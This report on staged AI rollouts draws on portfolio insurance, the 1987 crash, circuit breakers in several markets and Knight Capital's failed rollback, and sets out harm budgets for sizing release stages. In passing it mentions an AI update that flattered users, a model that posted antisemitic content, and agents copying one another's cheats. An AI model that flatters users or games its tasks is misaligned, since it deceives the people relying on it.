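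A long run of gains doesn't make the fund safer. Suppose shares rise until the cushion has doubled to 40. The portfolio is now worth 120, and the manager borrows 40 to hold 160 in shares. A sudden 30% fall would cost 48 and leave the fund 8 below its floor. The same fall at the start would have cost 24 and left it 4 below. The critical fall is still 25%, because the manager still holds four times the cushion in shares, which puts all the gains back at risk.

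### How often does the floor break?

Cont and Tankov calculate the chance that the floor breaks within *T* years as

*1 − exp(−T × rate)*

where the rate is the average number of sudden falls of at least 1/*m* per year. As in Merton's model, jumps arrive independently of one another, and continuous trading takes care of ordinary price movements.

To estimate the rate, they fitted a model to ten years of daily share prices for Microsoft and General Motors, ending in December 2006. For Microsoft, the model has about 28 sudden falls a year, averaging 2.6%, and falls become exponentially rarer as their size increases. They found that a manager willing to accept a 5% chance of breaking the floor within five years could use a multiplier of about 5.5 for Microsoft and 6 for General Motors. The table applies their formula and Microsoft estimates to other multipliers.

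| Multiplier | Sudden fall that breaks the floor | Average time between such falls | Chance of a break within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 2,100 years | 0.2% |
| 5 | 20% | 180 years | 3% |
| 6 | 17% | 37 years | 13% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 6 years | 58% |

Doubling the multiplier from 4 to 8 makes a break about 240 times as likely. But nobody can measure the rate of a once-in-2,100-years event from ten years of prices, so the top row depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. Cont and Tankov say their data show a relatively low level of jump risk, and suggest that managers could instead choose the size and frequency of jumps as a stress test.

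They also calculated how far below the guarantee a fund would end up after a break. Over three years, the chance of a break was similar for Microsoft and General Motors shares, but the average shortfall was much larger for Microsoft. With a multiplier of 5, it nearly equalled the initial investment. Microsoft's shares had returned about 30% a year and General Motors' roughly nothing, so the Microsoft fund had usually built up a much larger shareholding by the time the jump came. A staged rollout has the same weakness, because the releases that have gone well for longest have the most users.

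Once the floor breaks, the rule moves everything that remains into bonds. Colaneri, Mancinelli and Oliva (2024), in *On the optimal design of a new class of proportional portfolio insurance*, simulated a fund that followed the S&P 500 share index from 2006 to 2013 with a multiplier of 10. The fund broke its floor in the 2008 crash and then missed the whole recovery. Some managers pass gap risk to other investors by selling them "crash notes". These typically pay about one percentage point more than a standard interest rate, but the holders get back only part of their money if the portfolio suddenly drops by more than, say, 5%.

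### When many investors followed similar rules

The portfolio insurance that investors used in 1987 differed slightly from the constant-proportion rule. Jessen explains in *Constant Proportion Portfolio Insurance* that it used option theory to set the mix of shares and cash, and that Fischer Black later proposed that rule as a simpler variation. Both versions sell shares as prices fall.

By October 1987, investors had between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares under portfolio insurance, after more than fourfold growth that year. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the crash that followed, found that pension funds with portfolio insurance had typically put more of their money into shares because they believed they could get out quickly if the market started to fall.

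Between Wednesday 14 and Friday 16 October, the market fell by about 10%. Under a typical insurance formula, a fall of that size meant selling shares worth more than 20% of the portfolio. The insurers should therefore have sold at least $12 billion, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend, one adviser told a client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. Other traders could work out that more selling was coming, and some sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices.

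On Monday 19 October, the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6% and the main stock-index futures contract fell by 29%. Insurers mostly traded these futures, which are contracts whose value follows a share index and which are cheaper to trade than the shares themselves. They sold about $4 billion of futures that day, more than 40% of the volume excluding trades by the exchange's own dealers, and three of them sold nearly $2 billion of shares directly. This was still far less than the $20 billion to $30 billion that their formulas required them to sell within a few days. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2023) puts their actual sales over four trading days at $13.75 billion.

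The formulas assumed that somebody would buy at close to the last price. That is reasonable when one fund is selling, but not when tens of billions of dollars' worth of shares are sold at once. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms called this an "illusion of liquidity". Black observed that the few very large sellers on 19 October all seemed to be following strategies of buying after rises and selling after falls. Each round of selling could push the price down and trigger more selling under the formulas. Carlson (2007), in *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, notes that the *Wall Street Journal* had reported fears of this a week earlier. Carlson also explains that insurers ran their models only periodically and traded in batches, because constant recalculation was slow and trading was expensive, so their adjustments were much less smooth than the theory assumed.

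### How much of the crash did the insurers cause?

Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, the academics most closely associated with portfolio insurance, doubted that it could have caused the crash. They pointed out that insurers' sales on 19 October were only 0.2% of the value of the American stock market, and asked how selling one share in 500 could bring prices down by 20%. The futures regulator, the CFTC (1988), also rejected the idea of a downward spiral, concluding that it could explain at most a brief and limited realignment of prices, which was a result of the general fall and not its cause. According to Carlson, the Securities and Exchange Commission thought that portfolio insurance had done more damage because it concentrated and accelerated the selling and may have discouraged buyers, who couldn't tell how many more sales were coming.

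Kyle and Obizhaeva dispute the sceptics' calculation. They started with an earlier estimate of how far large orders move prices, based on about 400,000 such orders for American shares between 2001 and 2005. They then scaled it up to the whole market, assuming that the pace of trading matters more than clock time. By their measure, the whole market trades about 225 times faster than a less liquid individual share, so selling 5% of one day's volume in index futures is like selling 5% of the share's daily volume every day for 225 days. On this basis, the insurers' sales would have lowered prices by 17%, or by 12% to 14% if volume and volatility are measured over longer periods. The conventional method predicts a fall of only 0.6%, whereas prices actually fell by 32% that week.

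By their main estimate, the insurers were responsible for about half of the crash, but the method is imprecise. It predicts a fall of 46% for the crash of October 1929, when prices fell by 25%, and only 0.6% for the "flash crash" of May 2010, when they fell by 5%. Kyle had also worked for the task force whose account the estimate supports.

On Tuesday 20 October, the main futures exchange closed for about 45 minutes, which shut most insurers out of the market, and the Dow rose by 125 points. When the exchange reopened, the insurers resumed selling and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. The closure also hid the alarmingly low futures prices from other investors, so insurers may not have been the only cause of those swings. They probably made the crash considerably worse, but poor trade figures and a bill to end tax breaks for takeovers had set off the first falls. The task force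 recommended circuit breakers, which exchanges later adopted.

AI companies can move some users back to an old model without making the new one worse for everyone else, whereas each insurer's sales lowered the value of the shares that the others still held. But if hundreds of businesses rely on the same model and all plan to switch to the same rival when that model fails, the rival may not have enough servers for them, even if each business has tested its own switch successfully.

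### How large can the next stage safely be?

A company can apply the fund's logic to a rollout by setting a harm budget, the most harm it is willing to accept from a release. The budget plays the part of the cushion. The fund's manager needs to know how far shares could fall before the next trade, and the company needs to know how much harm each user could suffer before engineers stop a fault. Rearranging the loss formula from the start of the report gives

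*largest safe stage = remaining harm budget / (harm per user per hour × reaction time + lasting harm per user)*

With the online shop's earlier figures, a fault costs $5 per customer, which is $1 an hour for four hours plus $1 in payments the shop cannot recover. If the shop sets a budget of $100,000, it can safely release the assistant to 20,000 of its 100,000 customers, or 20%. The table applies this to a schedule of 1%, 5%, 25% and 100%.

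| Stage | Customers | Loss if the shop reacts in four hours | Longest reaction time within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | $5,000 | 99 hours |
| 5% | 5,000 | $25,000 | 19 hours |
| 25% | 25,000 | $125,000 | 3 hours |
| 100% | 100,000 | $500,000 | None |

The first two stages are safe. To move to 25%, the shop must first cut its reaction time to three hours. At full release, the unrecoverable payments alone would use up the whole budget, so reacting faster couldn't make it safe. The shop would have to hold payments until somebody had checked them, or accept a larger possible loss.

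The reaction time should come from past incidents or realistic drills, not from how long a rollback takes when everyone is ready. If the shop took 16 hours to react, as xAI did with Grok, it could release the assistant to about 5,900 customers. If it took five days, as OpenAI did with the flattering GPT-4o update, even the 1% stage would be too large.

Any loss reduces the budget for later stages, just as a fall in share prices reduces the fund's cushion. If a fault costs the shop $25,000 during the 5% stage, $75,000 of the budget is left, and the largest safe stage falls from 20,000 customers to 15,000.

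*Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) describes a more sophisticated version for ordinary software, an algorithm that sets the size of each stage automatically. The company chooses a budget and the largest acceptable chance of exhausting it, and divides that chance among the stages. If it divides a 5% chance equally among four stages, each gets about 1.3%. Before each stage, the algorithm uses the results so far to estimate how much better or worse the new version is, and how uncertain that estimate is. It then picks the largest group that keeps the risk within the stage's limit, up to half of all users, because an even split gives the most precise comparison. Zhao and colleagues' framework at Uber can also set the speed and scope of a rollout from the evidence so far and the company's tolerance for risk.

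### What does a quiet stage prove?

A fund's cushion grows because the fund has made money, but a week without incidents in a rollout adds nothing to the harm budget. Such a week can justify a larger stage only by showing that the new version is probably less harmful than the company had feared.

A rollout stage without failures is very good evidence that a release has no common faults. Suppose engineers believe there is a 10% chance that a release contains a fault that affects one conversation in 100. After 1,000 conversations without a failure, that chance drops to about one in 200,000. If the suspected fault instead affects one conversation in 100,000, the same 1,000 conversations lower the chance only from 10% to 9.9%. If the fault needs a trigger that nobody in the first group of users can produce, the chance stays at 10%.

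An algorithm that uses averages can therefore expand a release too quickly. Suppose customers' value to the shop typically varies by about $10, and the first 1,000 customers on the new assistant are worth as much, on average, as 1,000 on the old one. In a simplified version of the calculation by Li and colleagues, the new assistant could still be worth about $1 less per customer, at the 1.3% risk level. The $100,000 budget would then cover the possible loss on nearly all 100,000 customers, so the algorithm would immediately expand the release to its limit of 50,000 customers.

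But suppose the assistant also leaks the private data of one customer in 10,000, and each leak costs the shop $50,000. Nine times out of ten, no leak would occur among the 1,000 customers in the first stage. At 50,000 customers, the shop should expect about five leaks, costing $250,000. Li and colleagues' method can handle many kinds of unusual data because averages over large groups tend to follow a bell curve, but 1,000 customers are far too few for that when a fault is this rare and costly. Their basic model also assumes that the new version has the same average effect at every stage, and that one user's outcome doesn't depend on whether others have the new version. Agents that copy one another's cheats would violate the second assumption.

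The next group of users may also differ from the last. Zhao and colleagues warn that a feature tested in a couple of cities can still cause trouble when a company releases it everywhere. Even the same users can become more exposed as they learn to trust a system. If the shop's customers begin to use the assistant twice as often, a fault that occurs at the same rate per conversation will do twice as much damage per customer per hour, even though the official size of the stage hasn't changed. The pension funds of 1987 had similarly increased their exposure because they felt protected.

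Severity is the hardest number to estimate. Cont and Tankov had about 2,500 daily prices for each share, all in dollars, and still had to guess the shape of the rarest falls. AI companies have published precise dates for only a handful of failures, and they have no common unit for comparing flattery with antisemitic posts or deleted files. Developers could follow Cont and Tankov's advice and treat severity as a stress test, with separate budgets for different kinds of harm. The largest safe stage depends heavily on the severity they assume. If a fault costs the shop $10 per customer per hour instead of $1, that stage shrinks from 20,000 customers to about 2,400, and the planned 5% stage is already too big.

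## Do trading halts stop a sudden fall?

A harm budget, set before a fault begins, limits how many people the fault can reach. Stock exchanges also use circuit breakers, which respond when prices are already falling by halting trading once prices have moved by a set amount. American exchanges adopted them in 1988, after the crash that portfolio insurance had probably made worse, and nearly every large exchange now has them in some form. Their record is a good test of whether an automatic stop can contain an abrupt failure.

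### How exchanges interrupt trading

The broadest kind of circuit breaker stops trading in every share at once. In the United States, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close stops the market for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20% closes it for the day. The first two levels stop applying at 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the close, according to the investor guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*. Each of these two levels can stop the market only once a day, according to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024). If the index recovers after the first halt and then falls back to a 7% loss, trading continues unless the loss reaches 13%.

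During a halt, investors can still place and cancel many kinds of order. The exchange then holds an auction to match the waiting orders at a single price. On some American exchanges, this price must be within set limits. If it isn't, the exchange automatically widens the limits and tries the auction again five minutes later.

A circuit breaker can also cover a single share. American exchanges keep each share within a price band, which for most large companies is 5% above and below the average price of the previous five minutes. If that average is $100, nobody can trade the share below $95, and if the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes. Because the band moves with the price, it stops sudden jumps but not a steady decline. A share that lost 4% every five minutes would never reach the edge of its band, yet it would be down 39% after an hour.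 The market-wide circuit breakers use the previous day's close as their baseline, so they respond to both kinds of fall, but only after the market has dropped 7%.

South Korea also has a milder measure called a sidecar. When futures on its main share index move by 5% and stay there for a minute, the exchange suspends program trading, in which computers buy or sell many shares together, for five minutes, while other trading continues. *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) reports that the United States scrapped its own sidecars in 1999 after its securities regulator, the SEC, found that halts could interfere with how buyers and sellers arrive at the right price. Hong Kong lets people keep trading a volatile share for five minutes, but only within a price band.

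### Why a pause might help

The main argument for halts comes from a 1991 paper by Greenwald and Stein, which the economist Lucy Ackert summarises in the Government Office for Science's *The impact of circuit breakers on market outcomes*. Suppose a share trades at 90 and a pension fund thinks it is worth 95. Normally the fund would buy. But when sell orders pour in during a crash, the price changes so fast that the fund's order might go through at 80 or at 100. Greenwald and Stein call this transactional risk. If this risk keeps enough buyers away, the price falls further, even though many of them think the share is cheap.

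A halt followed by an auction reduces this risk. The London Stock Exchange, for example, continuously publishes the price at which the waiting orders would match. The fund can watch that price settle at, say, 88 and then decide whether to buy. A halt should therefore help most when a flood of orders has pushed the price too low. If bad news means the share is worth only 70, a halt just postpones the fall.

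A halt might also stop a run, in which investors sell a sound share only because they expect others to sell first, just as depositors can empty a sound bank. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) calls circuit breakers the standard tool against such runs, but also "ill-understood and understudied".

### Why a known threshold might do harm

The best-known objection to trading halts, from Subrahmanyam's *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994), is that the prospect of a halt can speed up a fall. Suppose an investor has to sell 1,000 shares today and plans to sell 100 every half-hour, to avoid pushing the price down. By late morning the index has fallen 6.5%, and trading halts at 7%. The investor may soon be unable to sell, so it is safer to sell all the remaining shares now. If many investors do the same, they push the index past 7% and cause the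 halt they feared. Economists call this the magnet effect.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed model of the market. As prices approach the threshold, volatility rises sharply, trading surges and large falls become more likely than large rises. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?*, whether a halt leaves investors better or worse off depends on why they trade. It prevents useful trades if they mostly trade to share risks, but can protect them from their own mistakes if they mostly speculate irrationally.

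An exchange could weaken the magnet effect by making halts less predictable, because traders can't rush to trade before a threshold they don't know. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) describes this suggestion, which Subrahmanyam made in a later paper. But investors couldn't plan for an unpredictable halt, and officials would have to decide quickly in the middle of a panic.

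### Why simple comparisons mislead

American exchanges have halted the whole market on only five days, one in 1997 and four in March 2020. Prices were already falling sharply on all five, and we can't know what they would have done without a halt.

Comparing the minutes before a halt with the minutes after it tends to overstate the halt's benefit. Trading stops when conditions are close to their worst, so they would probably have improved somewhat in the next half-hour even without the halt.

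Comparing shares that halted with shares that nearly did has the opposite fault. A share counts as a near miss only if its price turned back before the limit, so the comparison group consists of shares that happened to calm down. Brugler, Linton and colleagues (2018) demonstrated the problem in *The cross-sectional spillovers of single stock circuit breakers* by inventing a 7% limit. Shares that crossed it went on to show much higher volatility and trading volume although no halt had taken place, so this kind of comparison can wrongly attribute such increases to a halt.

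In 2001, Ackert and two colleagues made a cleaner comparison by having volunteers trade in three kinds of experimental market. In one, a large price move closed the market for the rest of the session; in another, it caused a temporary halt; and in the third, trading never stopped. The volunteers traded faster when a halt was near, as Subrahmanyam had predicted, but prices strayed no further from their expected value than in the market without halts. The experiment therefore supports the magnet effect's prediction of a rush to trade, but not its prediction of damage to prices. However, real investors have far more at stake than volunteers, and many trade with borrowed money.

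Evidence from real markets is divided. Sifat and Mohamad list 33 studies of the magnet effect, of which 21 found it and 12 did not. Among the studies that used prices from within the trading day, which suit the question better than closing prices, a similar share found it (14 of 21). The effect appears less often in futures than in shares. Most of the studies concern limits on single securities. A few found a mild repellent effect, in which prices turned back as they neared the limit.

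### Where did markets end up after a halt?

The table compares the fall that set off each of nine market-wide halts with the fall by the end of the same day.

| Day | Index | Fall that set off the first halt | Length of halt | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October 1997 | Dow Jones | 4.5% | 30 minutes | 7.2% |
| 4 January 2016 | CSI 300 (China) | 5% | 15 minutes | About 7% |
| 7 January 2016 | CSI 300 (China) | 5% | 15 minutes | About 7% |
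| 9 March 2020 | S&P 500 | 7% | 15 minutes | 7.6% |
| 12 March 2020 | S&P 500 | 7% | 15 minutes | 9.5% |
| 16 March 2020 | S&P 500 | 7% | 15 minutes | 12.0% |
| 18 March 2020 | S&P 500 | 7% | 15 minutes | 5.2% |
| 28 July 2026 | KOSPI (Korea) | 8% | 20 minutes | 10.8% |
| 15 October 2026 | KOSDAQ (Korea) | 8% | 20 minutes | Over 7% |

On seven of the nine days, the index closed below the level at which trading had first stopped, so a pause can't be expected to stop prices from falling further in most cases. The halts didn't necessarily cause the later losses, because the same bad news was still there when trading resumed.

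In the crash of 1987, trading halts on the Tel Aviv exchange seemed to smooth the fall but did not prevent it, according to a study that Ackert cites. *Critical Market Crashes* reports that France, Switzerland and Israel all had strict circuit breakers that year and also some of the largest losses.

### China's four-day experiment

Chinese shares fell 45% between June and August 2015, and the government responded with a market-wide circuit breaker. From 1 January 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day.

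On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index reached the 5% threshold at 1:12 p.m. Within seven minutes of trading resuming after the halt, the fall reached 7% and the market closed. On 7 January, the first halt came at 9:42 a.m., 12 minutes after the market opened. Trading resumed at about 9:57, and by 9:58 the market had closed for the day. Investors could trade for only about 13 minutes of a four-hour session. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker from the next morning, after the market had lost more than 10% in four days.

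Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, looked for three signs of a magnet effect in second-by-second prices of Chinese share-index futures. As the index approached the threshold for a halt, they found neither a greater chance that the next price change would be a fall nor a rise in ordinary volatility. But sudden price jumps, especially downward ones, became significantly more likely. Investors also became more eager to trade immediately, while the supply of waiting orders for them to trade against did not grow.

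The researchers then made the same calculation for a period before the circuit breaker existed, when the index had also moved far enough to have triggered it. In that period, the distance to what later became the threshold had no significant effect on jumps. This is some of the best evidence for the magnet effect, because it compares similar falls with and without the rule. If Jian and colleagues are right, the circuit breaker increased the kind of movement that hedges can't follow.

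But the rule was in force for only four days and halted trading on two of them. Jian and colleagues say there was no major economic news during those days. That is debatable, because China's central bank set an unusually weak exchange rate for the yuan on the morning of 7 January, which alarmed investors around the world. Sifat and Mohamad's survey includes two other studies of the same episode, which reach different conclusions about whether there was a magnet effect.

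China's design was also unusually bad because its two thresholds were only two percentage points apart. When trading resumed after the first halt, traders knew that a small further fall would prevent them from selling until the next day, which gave them a strong reason to sell immediately. In the United States, the first two thresholds are six points apart. China's failure is therefore strong evidence against low, closely spaced thresholds, but weaker evidence against circuit breakers in general.

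### Four halts in March 2020

As the Covid-19 pandemic spread, 7% falls in the S&P 500 triggered market-wide trading halts in America on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020. The halts mostly worked as designed. More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading promptly each time, and every share in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022). Some options exchanges reacted slowly and had to cancel about 5,000 trades made after the halts had begun.

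On the first three days, the halt came within six minutes of the market opening. On 16 March it came after one second, because prices had collapsed before trading began. A halt could not have protected anybody from that fall because investors, like the option seller in the earlier example, had no chance to trade at the prices in between.

The New York Stock Exchange concluded that the halts had calmed the market without harming it. The SEC accepted that they did not appear to have done harm and made the rules permanent, although it found the evidence that they had reduced volatility "not conclusive".

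The exchange had also argued that on three of the four days the market stayed near the 7% level for most of the rest of the day. Kodres quotes this in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?* as a sign that the halts slowed the selling, but notes that prices had seemed to accelerate towards the threshold. The exchange's claim seems overstated, since the index closed down 9.5% on 12 March.

Two studies looked at these four days in more detail. The first is by the World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, which summarises it in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. The researchers compared trading before and after each halt in shares at the bottom of the S&P 500 and others just outside it. After the halts, share prices stabilised, selling pressure eased, and prices reflected information better. The researchers also found that traders held back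 from aggressive trading just before the halts, which is the opposite of a magnet effect.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compared the change around the halts with the change in a comparison group over the same interval, a method called difference-in-differences. It found that volatility rose immediately after trading resumed, as did the spread, the gap between the best prices at which people could buy and sell. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest.

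Each study found that the halts relieved the pressure to sell. Greenwald and Stein's theory predicts this, because a pause should bring back buyers who had stayed away. Each study also seems to have found that spreads widened after the market reopened, judging by Investment Executive's report on the federation's paper. The findings differ on whether trading became calmer straight away.

The difference-in-differences study is more convincing on this point, because a simple before-and-after comparison tends to make a halt look more effective than it was. The federation also represents the exchanges that run the halts, although that doesn't make its measurements wrong. A more basic weakness of both studies is that no American share kept trading during the halts, so any comparison group has to come from another time or another market. Three of the halts also came so soon after the opening that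 researchers had only a few minutes of normal trading in which to look for a magnet effect.

### Korea's halts in 2026

South Korea has had many more trading halts recently. On 6 November 2026, the exchange halted trading in KOSPI shares at 9:03 a.m., three minutes after the opening, because the main index had fallen by more than 8%. It was the tenth market-wide halt of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

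By late September, the exchange had also used sidecars 49 times on the KOSPI and 32 times on the smaller KOSDAQ market, according to *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (Im, 2026). In all of 2008, during the global financial crisis, it used them 26 times on the KOSPI and 19 times on the KOSDAQ.

The two days at the end of July show how little a sidecar can do against a broad sell-off. On 28 July, the KOSPI opened 5.26% lower and soon triggered a sidecar. Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) reported that the index kept falling, and that by 10:16 a.m. it was down 8.04% and all trading had stopped. It closed 10.84% lower. The next day, a sidecar at about 10:55 a.m. was again followed by a full halt, at 12:31 p.m., according to Prokerala's *Seoul shares in free fall, bourse operator issues circuit breaker for Kospi* (2026).

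The outcome was better in October. On the 15th, the KOSDAQ triggered a sidecar and then a full halt, but it recovered slightly from its 8% fall before the close. By the following afternoon it had risen 5.27%, so fast that the exchange imposed another sidecar to slow the buying (The Korea Times, *KRX issues buy-side sidecar amid KOSDAQ's sharp increase*, 2026). Some of the selling on the 15th was probably an overreaction, which is when a pause should help most, but one day is not enough to tell whether this pause helped.

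Critics quoted by Lee say that orders pile up during a five-minute sidecar and then arrive all at once, and that investors hurry to trade before it begins. Defenders of the sidecar reply that share prices had risen too far and had to fall. Both could be right, since a sidecar could make trading worse for a few minutes without changing where prices end up.

Much of the increase in halts happened because the market became more volatile while the threshold stayed the same. *Preying on Leveraged ETFs* (2026) compares the Korean market before and after the launch of funds that magnify the daily moves of two companies, which together make up about half the market. The KOSPI's volatility rose from 19.5% a year to 86.1%. Dividing by the square root of the roughly 252 trading days in a year gives a typical daily move of 1.2% before the launch and 5.4% after. The 8% threshold was therefore more than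 six times a typical day's move in the earlier period but only one and a half times in the later one. The sidecar's 5% threshold was smaller than a typical day's move in the later period. If daily moves in that period followed a bell curve, the index would close at least 8% lower on about one day in 14.

The rules for sidecars date from 2001. When an emergency safeguard goes off every few days, investors learn to plan their trades around it.

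### Halts in single shares

Single-share halts are much more common than market-wide ones, and other shares keep trading, so researchers have more to compare. The results still conflict.

Lee, Ready and Seguin (1994) compared halts on the New York Stock Exchange with periods when the same share had moved just as much, at the same time of day, without a halt. On the first full day after a halt, trading volume was 230% higher than in the comparison periods and volatility was 50% to 115% higher. However, exchange staff called these halts when important news was due or when buy and sell orders were badly out of balance. The halts may therefore have coincided with more dramatic news than the comparison periods, despite the similar price moves. The researchers still found an effect after adjusting for press coverage, but that is a rough measure of how important news is.

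Brugler and colleagues avoided part of this problem by measuring how other shares behaved when one share was halted or came close to being halted. They used transactions in 600 London shares in July and August 2011, when a share in one of the 100 largest companies was halted if its price moved 5% from the last trade or 10% from the last auction. They compared at least 169 halts with occasions when a share had come within 1% of its limit, matched by date and time of day.

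During a real halt, the volatility of other shares was lower by about half a standard deviation. Their spreads narrowed by only about 5% of a standard deviation, and the halt had no clear effect on their trading volume or returns. Halting one share can apparently stop trouble from spreading to others, perhaps because dealers who are losing money on the falling share no longer have to sell other shares to cover their losses.

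A study of 54 American halts found the opposite, with large price moves and heavy trading in other shares. American rules at the time halted trading in a share only after its price moved 10% within five minutes, and Brugler and colleagues suggest that those halts mostly followed abnormal trading in a single company's shares. They also warn that the two months they studied included no crisis as severe as some others, and that halts might spread stress in a worse one.

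This seems to have happened on 24 August 2015. American exchanges had introduced halts for individual securities after the "flash crash" of 2010, and that day they halted 327 exchange-traded funds more than 1,000 times in total, according to BloombergQuint's *Do ‘Circuit Breakers’ Calm Markets or Panic Them?*. An exchange-traded fund holds a collection of shares and trades like a share. Dealers normally keep its price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. When some of the holdings stop trading, dealers can't be sure what the fund is worth, so they offer worse prices or withdraw. The fund's price then drops, which triggers a halt in the fund too. Futures on share indexes had also stopped trading overnight, which left investors with little idea of where shares would open.

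Each halt made sense for the security concerned. Together, they took away the prices that people needed to value everything else.

### Five seconds in the flash crash

The most successful trading halt on record may also be the shortest. It came on 6 May 2010, after a large American fund manager used an automated program to sell a great many share-index futures. Markets were already nervous about European government debt, and buyers could not keep up with the sales. A report by the staffs of the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, found that the price of the main futures contract fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

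At 2:45:28 p.m., the exchange's computers paused trading in that contract for five seconds because they had calculated that the next orders in the queue would set off a chain of sales and push the price down too far. During the pause, selling pressure eased and buyers returned. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise, even though the fund manager's program was still selling.

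Five seconds is far too short for a person to reconsider an investment, but it is long for the trading programs that were doing much of the buying and selling. The pause also came before the next sales could go through, whereas an ordinary circuit breaker triggers only after the price has fallen.

The pause covered only the futures. Individual American shares had no such mechanism and kept trading. Over about 20 minutes, more than 300 securities traded at least 60% below their earlier prices, some for as little as one cent, while a few others sold for $100,000. The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger because it required a 10% fall and the market fell by about 9% at most. Regulators later lowered the threshold to 7% and introduced the price bands for single shares.

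This is a single case, and the futures price might have recovered without the pause. But the timing fits Greenwald and Stein's theory unusually well. A mass of sell orders had pushed the price down without matching bad news, and buyers came back as soon as the orders stopped.

### Threshold, scope and reopening

The successes and failures differ most in three features of the design.

A threshold has to be far enough from normal trading that investors rarely think about it. In 1997, the American thresholds were fixed numbers of points on the Dow Jones index. The index had risen so much that the first threshold, 350 points, was a fall of only 4.5%. On 27 October the market stopped for 30 minutes, reopened, and soon fell to the second threshold as well. Sifat and Mohamad describe research which found that investors cancelled many buy orders that day in the nine minutes before prices neared the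 threshold. Regulators switched to percentages the following year. Korea's experience suggests that percentages can also go out of date, and that a threshold should reflect how volatile the market has been recently.

A high threshold allows a larger loss before trading halts. The flash crash ended before the market had fallen the 10% needed to trigger a halt, but by then many investors had sold shares at absurd prices.

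The scope of a halt matters because traders can switch to whatever is still trading. If shares stop trading but futures on the same shares do not, people who want to sell will sell futures. American exchanges therefore halt shares, options and futures together. A halt in only one share can protect the rest of the market while leaving it open, as in London in 2011, provided the trouble is confined to that share.

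The third feature is how trading reopens. An auction gives buyers a price they can rely on, and London adds a random delay of up to 30 seconds so that nobody can place a misleading order at the last moment. China's market reopened with its second threshold only two percentage points away. American firms rehearse the whole procedure, and some have to join an industry-wide test at least once a year. NYSE Regulation's *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* (2026) announced one for 11 April. An AI company that halts a service will also have to work out how to restart it, with users' requests piling up in the meantime.

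A halt can be useful even if it doesn't stop prices from falling. Kodres points out that it gives exchanges time to process a backlog of trades. It also gives clearing houses, the firms that guarantee futures trades, time to collect more money from members who are losing and to check whether their members can still pay. If investors begin to doubt that their trades will go through or that the other side will pay, a fall in prices can turn into something much worse.

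But trades made during the fall normally stand after a halt. An investor who sold on the morning of 18 March 2020, when the index was down almost 7%, had already taken that loss when the halt began. The index then recovered part of its fall by the close, which helped only investors who still held their shares.

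## What does rollback fail to undo?

A rollback can stop further damage, but it does not undo earlier damage. It can also fail to stop the damage, or add to it, because restoring an old version depends on several conditions that engineers rarely test together.

### What a working rollback needs

To roll back, the engineers need an intact copy of the earlier version that still suits today's conditions. If the online shop extended its returns deadline last week, restoring last month's assistant may bring back the old deadline. A shop that rents its model from an AI company also depends on that company to keep the old model available.

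They also need enough machines. Suppose a service needs 1,000 servers and has 200 to spare. The engineers load the old model onto the spare servers and move a fifth of the traffic to them, which frees another 200 servers for the next batch. Five batches of 30 minutes each take two and a half hours. With only 50 spare servers, the switch takes 20 batches, or ten hours. (OpenAI needed about 24 hours for GPT-4o.)

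The prompt, the tools and the stored data have to match the old version too. If the shop's new assistant saves refunds in a new format, the old one may not be able to read them. Qin and colleagues observe that canary releases and similar methods were developed for web services that keep no record between requests, while a robot may be halfway through a movement when its software changes. Their upgrade process therefore checks in advance that rollback and safe stopping will still work with the new version. Even so, rollback succeeded in only 79.8% of the simulated cases in which behaviour drifted after an upgrade.

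If the copy, the machines, the prompt, the tools and the data are each in order 95% of the time, independently of one another, all five are in order at once only 77% of the time.

### Knight Capital's rollback

Knight Capital, a brokerage firm that handled about 10% of all trading in American listed shares in 2012, lost more than $460 million on 1 August that year because of a faulty software release. One of its attempts to fix the fault was a rollback, which made it worse. The fullest account is the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

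Knight's order router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller orders for the exchanges. It still contained a feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded so far and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to an earlier step in the program and didn't retest Power Peg. If anything switched Power Peg on again, it would keep sending orders without limit.

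In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, due to start on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the yes/no flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight released the code in stages from 27 July, a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

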